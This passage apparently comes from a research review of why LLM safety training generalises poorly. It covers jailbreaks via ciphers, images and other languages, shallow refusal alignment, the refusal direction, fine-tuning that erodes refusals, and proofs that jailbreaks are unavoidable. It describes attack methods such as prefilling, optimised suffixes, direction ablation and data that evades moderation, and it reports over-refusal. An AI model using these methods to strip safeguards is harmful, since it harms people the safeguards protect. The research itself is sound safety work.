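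Inserting extra characters did not follow this pattern. With 30% insertions, scores on the ordinary tests fell almost to zero, but the model still gave harmful answers 45% of the time. People checked 100 of the responses and found that 44 were at least partly relevant to the request. A model seems to need only a rough idea of a request to produce a harmful response, so test scores can understate c.

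Larger commercial models could learn the form from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored only 0 to 7.3 points lower on the three tests than it did in plain text, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 0% to 12%. Some of this increase may come from harmful examples in the prompt, which the researchers included in at least one related test of Gemini, but they report a similar trend with only harmless examples.

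The same study found comparable losses in behaviour unrelated to refusing. In the new form, Gemini 3 Flash sided with a user's mistaken opinion 68.7% of the time, up from 52.0%, and chose stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions 15.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. Behaviour from the later stages of training may therefore carry over poorly in general. A simpler possible explanation is that an unfamiliar form causes more errors of every kind, but Gemini scored well on harmless tasks, which is evidence against this.

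### The same request in different structures

Artificial scripts make experiments clean, but few people would use them. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary differences, such as whether a request arrives as text or as a picture of text, in one message or several, and in English or another language. They set the demanding standard that a model that responds safely to one version of a request should respond safely to every version with the same meaning.

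For the image tests, they wrote 500 harmful requests and gave them to six commercial models from 2024. They ran each test three times and counted a request as successful if any answer gave even slight help. The table shows the results for plain text, for the text in one image, and for the same text split across several images.

| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
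| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Most of the models did worse with images than with text, as one would expect if most of their safety examples were text. But a single image was the worst case for Gemini 1.5 Flash and the best for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini did better with either kind of image than with text. A good result in one structure was therefore little help in predicting the result in another, and the ranking of structures differed between models.

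Dividing text among several messages gave equally uneven results. Broomfield and colleagues sent requests either whole or in parts, and asked for answers in a simple cipher, Welsh or Tamil. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several. However, of the requests that succeeded with Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% did so only when split and 8.3% only when whole. For GPT-4 with answers in Welsh, splitting the request instead lowered the success rate from 58% to 4%. The experiment measured only the effect of dividing a fixed text, so it doesn't show how well refusals hold up in long ordinary conversations.

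The translation results are some of the best evidence that refusals don't generally fail on unfamiliar inputs. Neither Gemini model gave a harmful answer to any request in Welsh or Tamil text, although both gave a few in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers stayed at 2% or below in all three languages. But GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 9% in English to 28% in Tamil, and Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 1% to 18%.

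The Gemini results could mean that refusals learned in English carried over to Welsh and Tamil. Google might instead have included these languages in safety training, so that refusals didn't need to carry over. The models may also have understood the prompts poorly. Averaged over all six models, the rate of proper understanding was only 44.82% for text in the two languages, though this average doesn't show how well the Gemini models did. For images of text in these languages, the rate was 2.83%, and harmful answers were correspondingly rarer than for images of English text.

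Unfamiliar inputs can also make models refuse too often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of harmless requests presented through unusual combinations of images. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that some forms, such as ciphers, may be more common in safety training than in the rest of a model's training. A model could then learn to treat the form itself as a sign of danger. This extends the idea of a mismatch, because refusals would depend on the balance between safety examples and ordinary examples in a given form, as well as on whether safety examples exist.

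Other studies altered prompts in different ways and reached similar conclusions. According to *StructTransform* (2025), safety training on requests in one structured data format did not carry over well to another. Peng (2024), in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, studied language games, which alter ordinary speech by a playful rule, and concluded that safety training fails to generalise across linguistic formats. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested 70 prompts on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4% by combining changes that mostly failed on their own.

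### Whether larger models close the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not resolve the conflict in the training objective. Larger models and more data would also extend the model's abilities to new kinds of input, which safety training would not necessarily reach. The forms a request for help could take might then multiply faster than developers could cover them.

The main evidence was a comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the larger GPT-4 on encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the requests, refused 6% and gave unclear responses to the other 91%, usually because it hadn't understood them. GPT-4 answered 34% and refused the other 66%. It was less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo on these requests because it could understand them.

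Excluding unclear responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused two of three encoded requests and GPT-4 refused 21 of 32, about the same share. Three requests are far too few for a firm comparison, but these figures don't suggest that GPT-4's refusals were weaker. GPT-4's comprehension had improved, while its refusal rate for encoded requests remained well below the 94% it reached in plain text.

The larger model did better on other inputs. The most successful role-play method worked on 97% of the curated requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75% with GPT-4. OpenAI had also changed the safety training between the two models, so size alone may not explain either this improvement or the decline on encoded text.

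A fair way to test whether refusals carry over less widely than abilities is to train models of several sizes on the same safety data, then measure both on forms of request that the data left out. If the gap in refusals between plain and unfamiliar forms shrank steadily with model size, while the ability to read the unfamiliar forms grew, that would count against the claim. A single highly capable model that reliably refused harmful requests in many forms would also count against it, if its developer could show that safety training had not included those forms.

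Among newer commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet's 12% in Li and colleagues' artificial script was much lower than Gemini 3 Flash's 43%, although both models scored well on science and mathematics in that script. A large gap is therefore not inevitable in a highly capable model. However, the researchers reached both models through their developers' services, and they suggest that filters and reasoning about the request can hide this kind of weakness. The difference between the two models may therefore have little to do with what safety training put in their weights.

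Comparisons between generations have a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a new model usually differs from the last in training data, methods and use of reasoning as well as size. Such results are evidence against the view that jailbreaks will remain as easy as they were in 2023, but they don't contradict the narrower claim that greater size alone is not enough.

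The prediction about abilities has proved more accurate. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 62% of requests in a common letter-shift cipher, and Wei and colleagues guessed that its successor might read the cipher reliably. Gemini 3 Flash could learn a less familiar substitution from examples within a single prompt. Adding refusals in the new form worked well for Llama3-8B, but it required knowing the form in advance. Developers cannot prepare examples for every substitution, because anyone can invent a new one.

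### Safeguards as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues concluded from this argument that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they called safety-capability parity. Their simplest example is a filter that runs on a smaller model. If the main model can decode a request and the filter cannot, the filter cannot detect harmful content in it. People who label training data face the same problem when they cannot read an encoded answer, and it would get worse as models learned subtler ways of writing.

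Experiments on rewriting requests support part of this view. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each input, including any images, into a plain English instruction. If the model refused the plain version, they blocked the original. This reduced the success rate of the two image-based attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. They recommend using a rewriting model at least as capable as the answering model, so that it understands every input the answering model does.

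The same result shows that matching ability is not enough by itself. GPT-4o served as both the rewriter and the answering model, so it was equally able to understand the requests with and without the rewriting step. That step put each request into a form in which the model's refusals worked. The experiment did not test whether an attacker who knew about the step could find inputs that the model would rewrite misleadingly.

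A safeguard does not always have to understand what it blocks. A weak filter could reject any text it cannot decode, which would stop many requests written in artificial scripts. But it would also over-refuse, rejecting harmless code, data and messages in rare languages. The case for parity is therefore strongest where a developer wants the model to remain useful on unusual inputs, since the safeguard must then distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the same form.

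## What safety training changes inside the network

In the experiments with artificial scripts, Llama3-8B could still refuse but often did not. This would make sense if safety training adds a fairly narrow behaviour and leaves the model's other abilities, including the ability to write harmful answers, mostly unchanged. Researchers can test this directly in open models by comparing token probabilities, internal activations and weights before and after safety training.

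### The first words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the pretrained models that Meta and Google built them from. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Gemma-7B-IT began 96.7% of its responses with a single stock phrase.

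Researchers tested the effect of a refusal phrase by making pretrained models, which had no safety training, continue responses that already began with one. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. In ordinary text, someone who writes "I cannot" rarely goes on to help, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making a refusal phrase the likely opening.

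To check whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each request. They then gave each model the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer y, and compared the predictions for token k:

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Qi and colleagues measured how far a chat model's predictions diverged from the pretrained model's at each token of a harmful answer, using the same divergence that reinforcement learning uses as a penalty. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest much as the pretrained model did. They call this shallow safety alignment.

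Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making its opening unlikely, without changing how the model would continue from that opening. Neither of the usual training stages does much to change the continuation. Contractors who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the algorithm to penalise.

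If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, the model can still produce harmful content once something gets it past them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. This shallow alignment could also help explain why repeated sampling can elicit harmful answers, since a single unlikely token at the start can lead to a continuation that safety training barely changed.

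### Training refusals deeper into the response

If shallowness causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues further fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request. The rest of the time, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to break off and refuse. They also included harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

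The divergence from the pretrained model rose at later tokens, as they intended, and attacks succeeded less often:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

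The first two attacks closely resemble the new training examples, so those improvements are the least surprising. The suffix attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters to add to the request, better tests whether the change carries over to less familiar attacks. Its success rate fell by half or more, but it still worked nearly one time in five. Shallowness seems to be only one cause of this weakness. Retraining made the model slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before retraining.

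Other training methods can also act on later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary Direct Preference Optimization with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses. Shallowness evidently results from how developers train models, and they can change it.

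### Refusal as a direction

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. At each layer, every token has a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and a point can lie far along a direction or hardly along it at all.

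Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the response. At each layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

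r = mean(activations for harmful requests) − mean(activations for harmless requests)

In an invented two-dimensional example, the average for harmful requests is (3, 1) and the average for harmless requests is (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction lies entirely along the first dimension. The researchers computed a candidate direction for every layer and position, then used further requests to choose the one that controlled refusal most effectively with little effect on other behaviour.

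A difference between averages could reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, such as their subjects, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on the activations. When they prevented a model from representing the chosen direction, it refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and gave unsafe answers instead. When they added the direction, models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction affects whether these models refuse.

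Removing refusal barely affected most other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes that a model might reasonably decline to answer. If refusal were closely tied to how these models understand requests, removing it should have lowered the other scores more.

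The refusal direction also helped explain one jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues added an optimised suffix that worked on their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, to 128 harmful requests. The activations then lay about as far along the refusal direction as for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length made little difference. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally drew information from the harmful request, but now drew it mostly from the optimised suffix. The researchers studied only one model and one suffix in this way, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

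### New components in the weights

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) used artificial text generated from a formal grammar, with safe samples, unsafe samples and jailbreaks made by modifying the unsafe ones. It found that safety fine-tuning mostly changed the weights in the left null space of the original weights.

If W is the matrix of weights in one layer, its left null space contains every direction u for which

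uᵀW = 0

These are directions in which the layer originally produced no output, whatever its input. Safety fine-tuning changes the layer's matrix from W to W' = W + ΔW. If ΔW lies entirely in this space, the layer keeps its old output and adds a new component. Later layers can use that component to separate unsafe inputs from safe ones. A jailbreak could then work by keeping the component small, so that the network processes an unsafe request much like a safe one. Keeping the old output would explain how a model can learn to refuse while losing few abilities, though a large model trained on ordinary language may not follow this pattern as neatly as a model trained on artificial text.

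### More than one kind of refusal

Models also decline requests that are ambiguous or that they cannot fulfill, and these refusals do not necessarily share a mechanism with refusals of harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular. The safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest.

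However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the ambiguous or unsupported requests. A single direction can therefore be used to control refusal without being the whole mechanism behind it.

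Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, describes two related later results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reported that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

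### Reasoning models that detect harm and answer anyway

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they respond, which in principle gives them more chances to notice that a request is dangerous. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that some open reasoning models detect the danger but then give harmful answers.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. For an activation vector h, it estimates the probability of refusal as

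σ(wᵀh + b)

where σ is again the logistic function and training sets w and b. They trained the probe on 256 examples, with refusals of harmful requests on one side and ordinary responses to harmless requests on the other. It was over 95% accurate on new examples.

In the models that failed safety tests most often, the probe's score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning and are nearly the same in every response. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the tests, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short in two of the models that did poorly on the tests, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

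Yin and colleagues interpret a high probe score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse, but it may show only that the model detected a harmful subject. In the probe's training data, all the refusals were responses to harmful requests and all the ordinary responses were to harmless ones, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects instead of an intention to refuse.

The researchers' experiments on attention heads give stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal near the end. A small number of heads lowered the refusal score at the final tokens. Switching off 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The researchers acknowledge that such interventions can damage other abilities and recommend further training instead.

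In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, training on the 700 examples where the score fell furthest reduced the attack success rate from 32.0% to 5.0% on JailbreakBench and from 19.0% to 6.0% on WildJailbreak. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples reduced these rates to 2.5% and 2.0%. Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement, which is easier to explain if the model could already recognise harmful requests and only needed to learn to act on that.

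*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar result by inserting, partway through a response, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A classifier could use the activations at that marker to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the response got longer. The ordinary tokens of the response gave a much weaker signal. Some of the information needed to refuse therefore remains available even after a model has started to comply.

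### Stock refusals as outliers

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that the form of the refusals in the training data makes them easy for a model to lose. A developer who trains a model to give the same short apology to thousands of different requests may be teaching it a fixed string of words with little connection to what each request means.

The researchers first measured how varied the responses of two chat models were, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of responses to harmless instructions and over 20% of responses to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to harmful instructions with the same phrase. Responses to harmful instructions also shared more wording throughout, as measured by self-BLEU, a score for how much the texts in a set overlap.

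In one experiment, researchers trained a model to respond to harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence about something unrelated, or with a safe response written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and it gave them to new harmful requests too. On this measure, learning to refuse looked much like learning to recite an arbitrary sentence. However, a model is expected to reproduce a fixed sentence more exactly than responses that vary, because a fixed sentence has only one correct answer.

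In the gradient test, Zhang and colleagues measured how each kind of target would change the weights. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest. They computed it for the final layer's weights, starting each time from the same Llama-3-8B model and the same four harmful requests.

| Target response | Loss | Gradient size | Similarity to fixed-refusal gradient |
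|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Safe response to the particular request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The high loss for the fixed refusal means that the original model gave it a low probability. Learning it took a large change to the weights, about as large as for the unrelated sentence, while the request-specific responses were already close to what the model might write. The test used only four requests and can't separate the effects of a response's length, relevance and likelihood under the original model.

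The proposed remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with responses that explain why the particular request is harmful and suggest something safer. Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 1,000 harmful requests paired with such responses and 9,000 harmless examples, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that received harmful responses before and after the fine-tuning.

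| Model | Fixed refusals, before → after | NEST, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST was better at both points in all three models, but every model still gave harmful responses to more than half the requests after the harmless fine-tuning. When preference training replaced example answers, NEST's advantage after further fine-tuning was only two to four percentage points. The wording of refusals therefore explains only part of their fragility.

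Explanations can also reveal information that a short refusal would withhold. On Llama-3-8B, NEST reduced the share of responses with at least moderately specific harmful content from 23.5% to 20.8%, but 5.2% of responses contained highly specific harmful content, compared with 4.0% for fixed refusals. Over-refusal was about the same, at 9.6% for NEST and 9.2% for fixed refusals.

The same study found mixed results from training refusals deeper. Adding Qi and colleagues' method to fixed refusals reduced Mistral's initial rate of harmful responses from 23.9% to 15.7%, but raised Llama-3-8B's from 41.9% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues had applied the method to a model that already refused reliably, while these models were learning to refuse for the first time from examples that included the start of a harmful answer.

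### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for their own purposes after its developer has safety-trained it. Qi and colleagues found that this can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, by amounts that vary widely depending on the data and the model. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while training it on school mathematics raised the rate to only 3.3%. Gemma's rate hardly changed in either case.

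The researchers then repeated the training with a constraint that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original chat model. After learning to summarise conversations this way, Llama-2 gave harmful answers only 3.2% of the time, and it summarised almost as well as without the constraint. This is further evidence that its refusals depended heavily on the first few tokens.

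Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tried to identify what makes harmless data dangerous. They took harmless instructions that a chat model would normally answer, changed them so that the model often refused, and kept the original harmless answers as training targets. Fine-tuning on this data teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, but it weakens refusals of harmful requests only under two conditions.

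Training a model to answer certain inputs makes it less inclined to refuse in general only if two conditions hold. First, the model must initially refuse many of those inputs, so that training changes its behaviour substantially. Second, the inputs must have no superficial feature that lets the model learn when to answer without this general change. If alarming words always appeared in the same place, for example, the model could learn to ignore words in that place.

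Researchers varied the number and placement of alarming words inserted into harmless instructions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With four words in a fixed position at the end, the model initially refused 94% of the instructions. After fine-tuning, it still refused nearly all harmful AdvBench requests, with only 5% of its responses lacking a refusal phrase. With the same four words scattered through the instructions, it initially refused 91%, but 69% of its AdvBench responses after fine-tuning lacked a refusal phrase. With a single scattered word, it initially refused only 33% of the instructions, and 11% of its AdvBench responses after fine-tuning lacked a refusal phrase. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 5% and 69% is unlikely to be due to chance.

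They then rewrote whole instructions, so the model had no fixed feature to learn. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 1.13 on AdvBench after training on the original harmless data, 2.82 after training on the rewritten data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. A moderation model flagged none of the rewritten examples, so a company that checks customers' fine-tuning data only for harmful content could miss this risk.

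In their experiments, the original harmless data did almost no damage to any of the three chat models. Harmless data from the same family did serious damage in Zhang and colleagues' study, probably because Zhang and colleagues used ten times as many harmless examples and their models had learned to refuse from only 1,000 harmful requests. Meta and Alibaba had trained the chat models much more extensively.

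### Evidence from larger and closed models

Most of these experiments used open models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Of the findings, the refusal direction has the best evidence in larger models. Refusal depended heavily on this one direction even in the largest models that Arditi and colleagues tested. When they removed it and left out the system prompt, the attack success rate for Llama-2 was 79.9% at 7 billion weights, 61.0% at 13 billion and 62.9% at 70 billion. For Qwen, it was 74.8% at 7 billion weights and 79.2% at 72 billion.

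Llama-2 was much harder to influence in this way with its usual system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Its rates fell to 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4%, although Qwen's barely changed. So refusals can depend on more than that one direction, even in an open model. Arditi and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to leading proprietary models.

Outside researchers can't measure the activations of closed frontier models or compare their weights before and after safety training. They can only see the models' responses, often with other safeguards in place. Zhang and colleagues note that many recent systems explain their refusals and suggest alternatives, as NEST does, but they consider this only suggestive evidence about frontier models. Longer explanations don't by themselves show that refusals have become harder to remove or that they extend beyond the first few tokens.

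Differences among the small models are another reason for caution. Gemma kept its refusals after fine-tuning that weakened Llama-2's, and some open reasoning models had no sudden drop in the refusal signal. These weaknesses depend on how a model is trained, so they may be milder in frontier models, which receive more safety training. Their developers could check by repeating Qi and colleagues' comparison on their own weights. If the safety-trained and pretrained models still made very different predictions a hundred tokens into a harmful answer, safety training would have affected much more of the answer than it did in Llama-2.

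## What the proofs of unavoidable failure show

Training Llama-2 to refuse even partway through a response made it harder to jailbreak, but one attack still worked nearly one time in five. More or better training might bring that rate close to zero. Several groups have tried to prove that some failures would always remain, but their proofs depend on assumptions that real models may only partly meet.

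### A small unwanted part and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two simpler models, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad part has a small weight α, so the probability of a text s is

P(s) = α · P_bad(s) + (1 − α) · P_good(s)

The parts might reflect different sources of pretraining text, such as polite and abusive writing. Safety training makes α small. With no prompt, a model with α = 10⁻⁶ writes like its bad part about one time in a million.

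A prompt changes these weights. After the prompt s, the weight of the bad part is

1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] · [P_good(s)/P_bad(s)])

If P_bad is much more likely than P_good to produce the prompt, then by Bayes' rule the prompt is evidence for the bad part, and the model's next sentence will probably come from that part.

The proof assumes that this evidence keeps building up. Suppose a text is sampled from P_bad one sentence at a time. Wolf and colleagues require that each new sentence favour P_bad over P_good by more than β on average, however long the text already is. They measure this as a KL divergence in nats (units of the natural logarithm). After k sentences, the average logarithm of P_bad(s)/P_good(s) is therefore above βk. At least one text must reach the average, so some prompt of k sentences multiplies the odds of the bad part by at least e^(βk). However small α is, this factor outweighs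 it when k is large enough.

They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. Their theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With β = 0.5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The log(1/α) term comes to about 28 sentences for α = 10⁻⁶ and about 55 for α = 10⁻¹². Setting ε to 0.1 adds about seven sentences in either case. So if the bad part is a million times rarer, the attacker needs only about 28 more sentences. Even α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would require only about 460.

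The same reasoning applies to some common defences. A well-behaved system prompt is evidence for the good part, so the attacker needs extra text in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals are also evidence for the good part, so the user has to write more in total than in a single message. If the developer returns the best of n generated answers, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, or about 14 when n is 1,000 and β is 0.5.

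### Whether real models behave like mixtures

Almost any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so assuming that a model's distribution is such a mixture is a weak assumption. The requirement that the worse part stay bad after every prompt is much stronger.

Suppose the bad part has a weight of 10⁻⁶ and writes only bad sentences. The whole model must produce a run of n bad sentences with a probability of at least one in a million, for every n. But a model that kept the chance of another bad sentence at 1%, whatever came before, would produce four in a row with a probability of only one in 100 million, so it could not contain such a part and the theorem would not apply to it.

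The theorem requires that bad text make further bad text more likely. It is not enough that language models generally give every sentence some tiny probability. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat was more likely to continue a harmful answer when they supplied more of it. After they retrained the model, it rarely continued such answers, so training can at least weaken the property the proof depends on.

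Wolf and colleagues ran their own tests mainly on Llama 2 13B Chat, using milder behaviours such as expressing anti-immigration views. They could not extract a bad part from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which would make the main term one to six sentences. In a test of agreeableness, the chat model switched to the unwanted behaviour after roughly three sentences, as their fitted values implied. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

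These results fit the theory, but the stand-in may not resemble any real component of the model. The scores also cover only the next sentence, which is enough to express an unpleasant opinion, but useful technical instructions usually take many sentences and have to be correct.

For the pretrained version of the model, the estimate of β was a fifth as large. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer, which lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it, but also more distinct, which shortens that prompt. If training cut α from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ while raising β from 1 to 5, the main term would fall from 4.6 sentences to 2.8. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

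### Counting safe and harmful answers

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a request into a concept, such as removing a stop sign, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept.

They start with pretraining and a PAC-Bayesian bound, a statistical limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Let f be the share of prompts that concern harmful concepts. With high probability, the average error on those prompts is at most

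(training error + ϱ) / f

where ϱ becomes smaller as the training data grows. The error is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the training error and ϱ are both 0.01 and f is 10%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model must have learned to answer them much as people do. If f is 1%, the limit is 2, which is no limit at all.

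This bound does not cover safety training, for which Su and colleagues use a geometric argument modelled on earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a classifier fail). For one harmful concept, they represent the model's output as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. A list is in the harmful zone if the harmful answers' probabilities add up to at least p, a small threshold. Possible harmful answers usually far outnumber the safe answers in the training data, so the harmful zone takes up nearly all the space of possible lists. With 1,000 possible answers, 900 of them harmful, a list chosen uniformly at random would give the harmful answers about 90% of the probability and almost never less than 1%.

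By changing the query, the attacker can move the list a distance of up to ε. The chance of a successful jailbreak is then at least

1 − C · (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with ε and with the proportion of answers that are harmful. C is the highest density of trained models, relative to a uniform spread, in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot escape. The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over the prompts an attacker might try.

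Safety training is meant to make C large. If training reliably put models deep inside the safe zone, C · (1 − Φ(a)) would be about 1 or more and the formula would guarantee nothing. This is possible even when there are many possible harmful answers, because a model can give 99.999% of the probability to a single refusal. Su and colleagues argue that real training falls short because developers can write only a limited number of safe answers. They also assume, without proof, that an attacker can find queries that move the output far enough.

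### How the training penalty keeps harmful answers available

The argument also requires harmful answers to survive safety training, and Su and colleagues attribute their survival to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The penalty ties the new model to a frozen copy that still gives harmful answers some probability. They propose a different comparison for harmful prompts:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s))

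The new model still receives the original prompt x, but the frozen model receives x_s, the same prompt with an added instruction to answer safely. Harmless prompts stay as they are. In the earlier stop-sign example, the frozen model refused 10% of the time, and training with λ = 1 raised the refusal rate only to 23%. If the safety instruction made the frozen model refuse 60% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 80%.

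The test of the change used a version of Mistral with 7 billion weights, trained using Direct Preference Optimization with and without the new comparison. Attack success rates were measured on two sets of harmful requests and averaged over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. MT-Bench measures helpfulness on a ten-point scale.

| Training | HarmBench | AdvBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 44.47% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
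| Ordinary preference training | 42.00% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| With the changed penalty | 36.95% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

On HarmBench, the change reduced the success rate of every attack but made the model slightly less helpful. Adding the safety instruction to harmless prompts too made the model less safe, which suggests the benefit came from treating harmful prompts differently.

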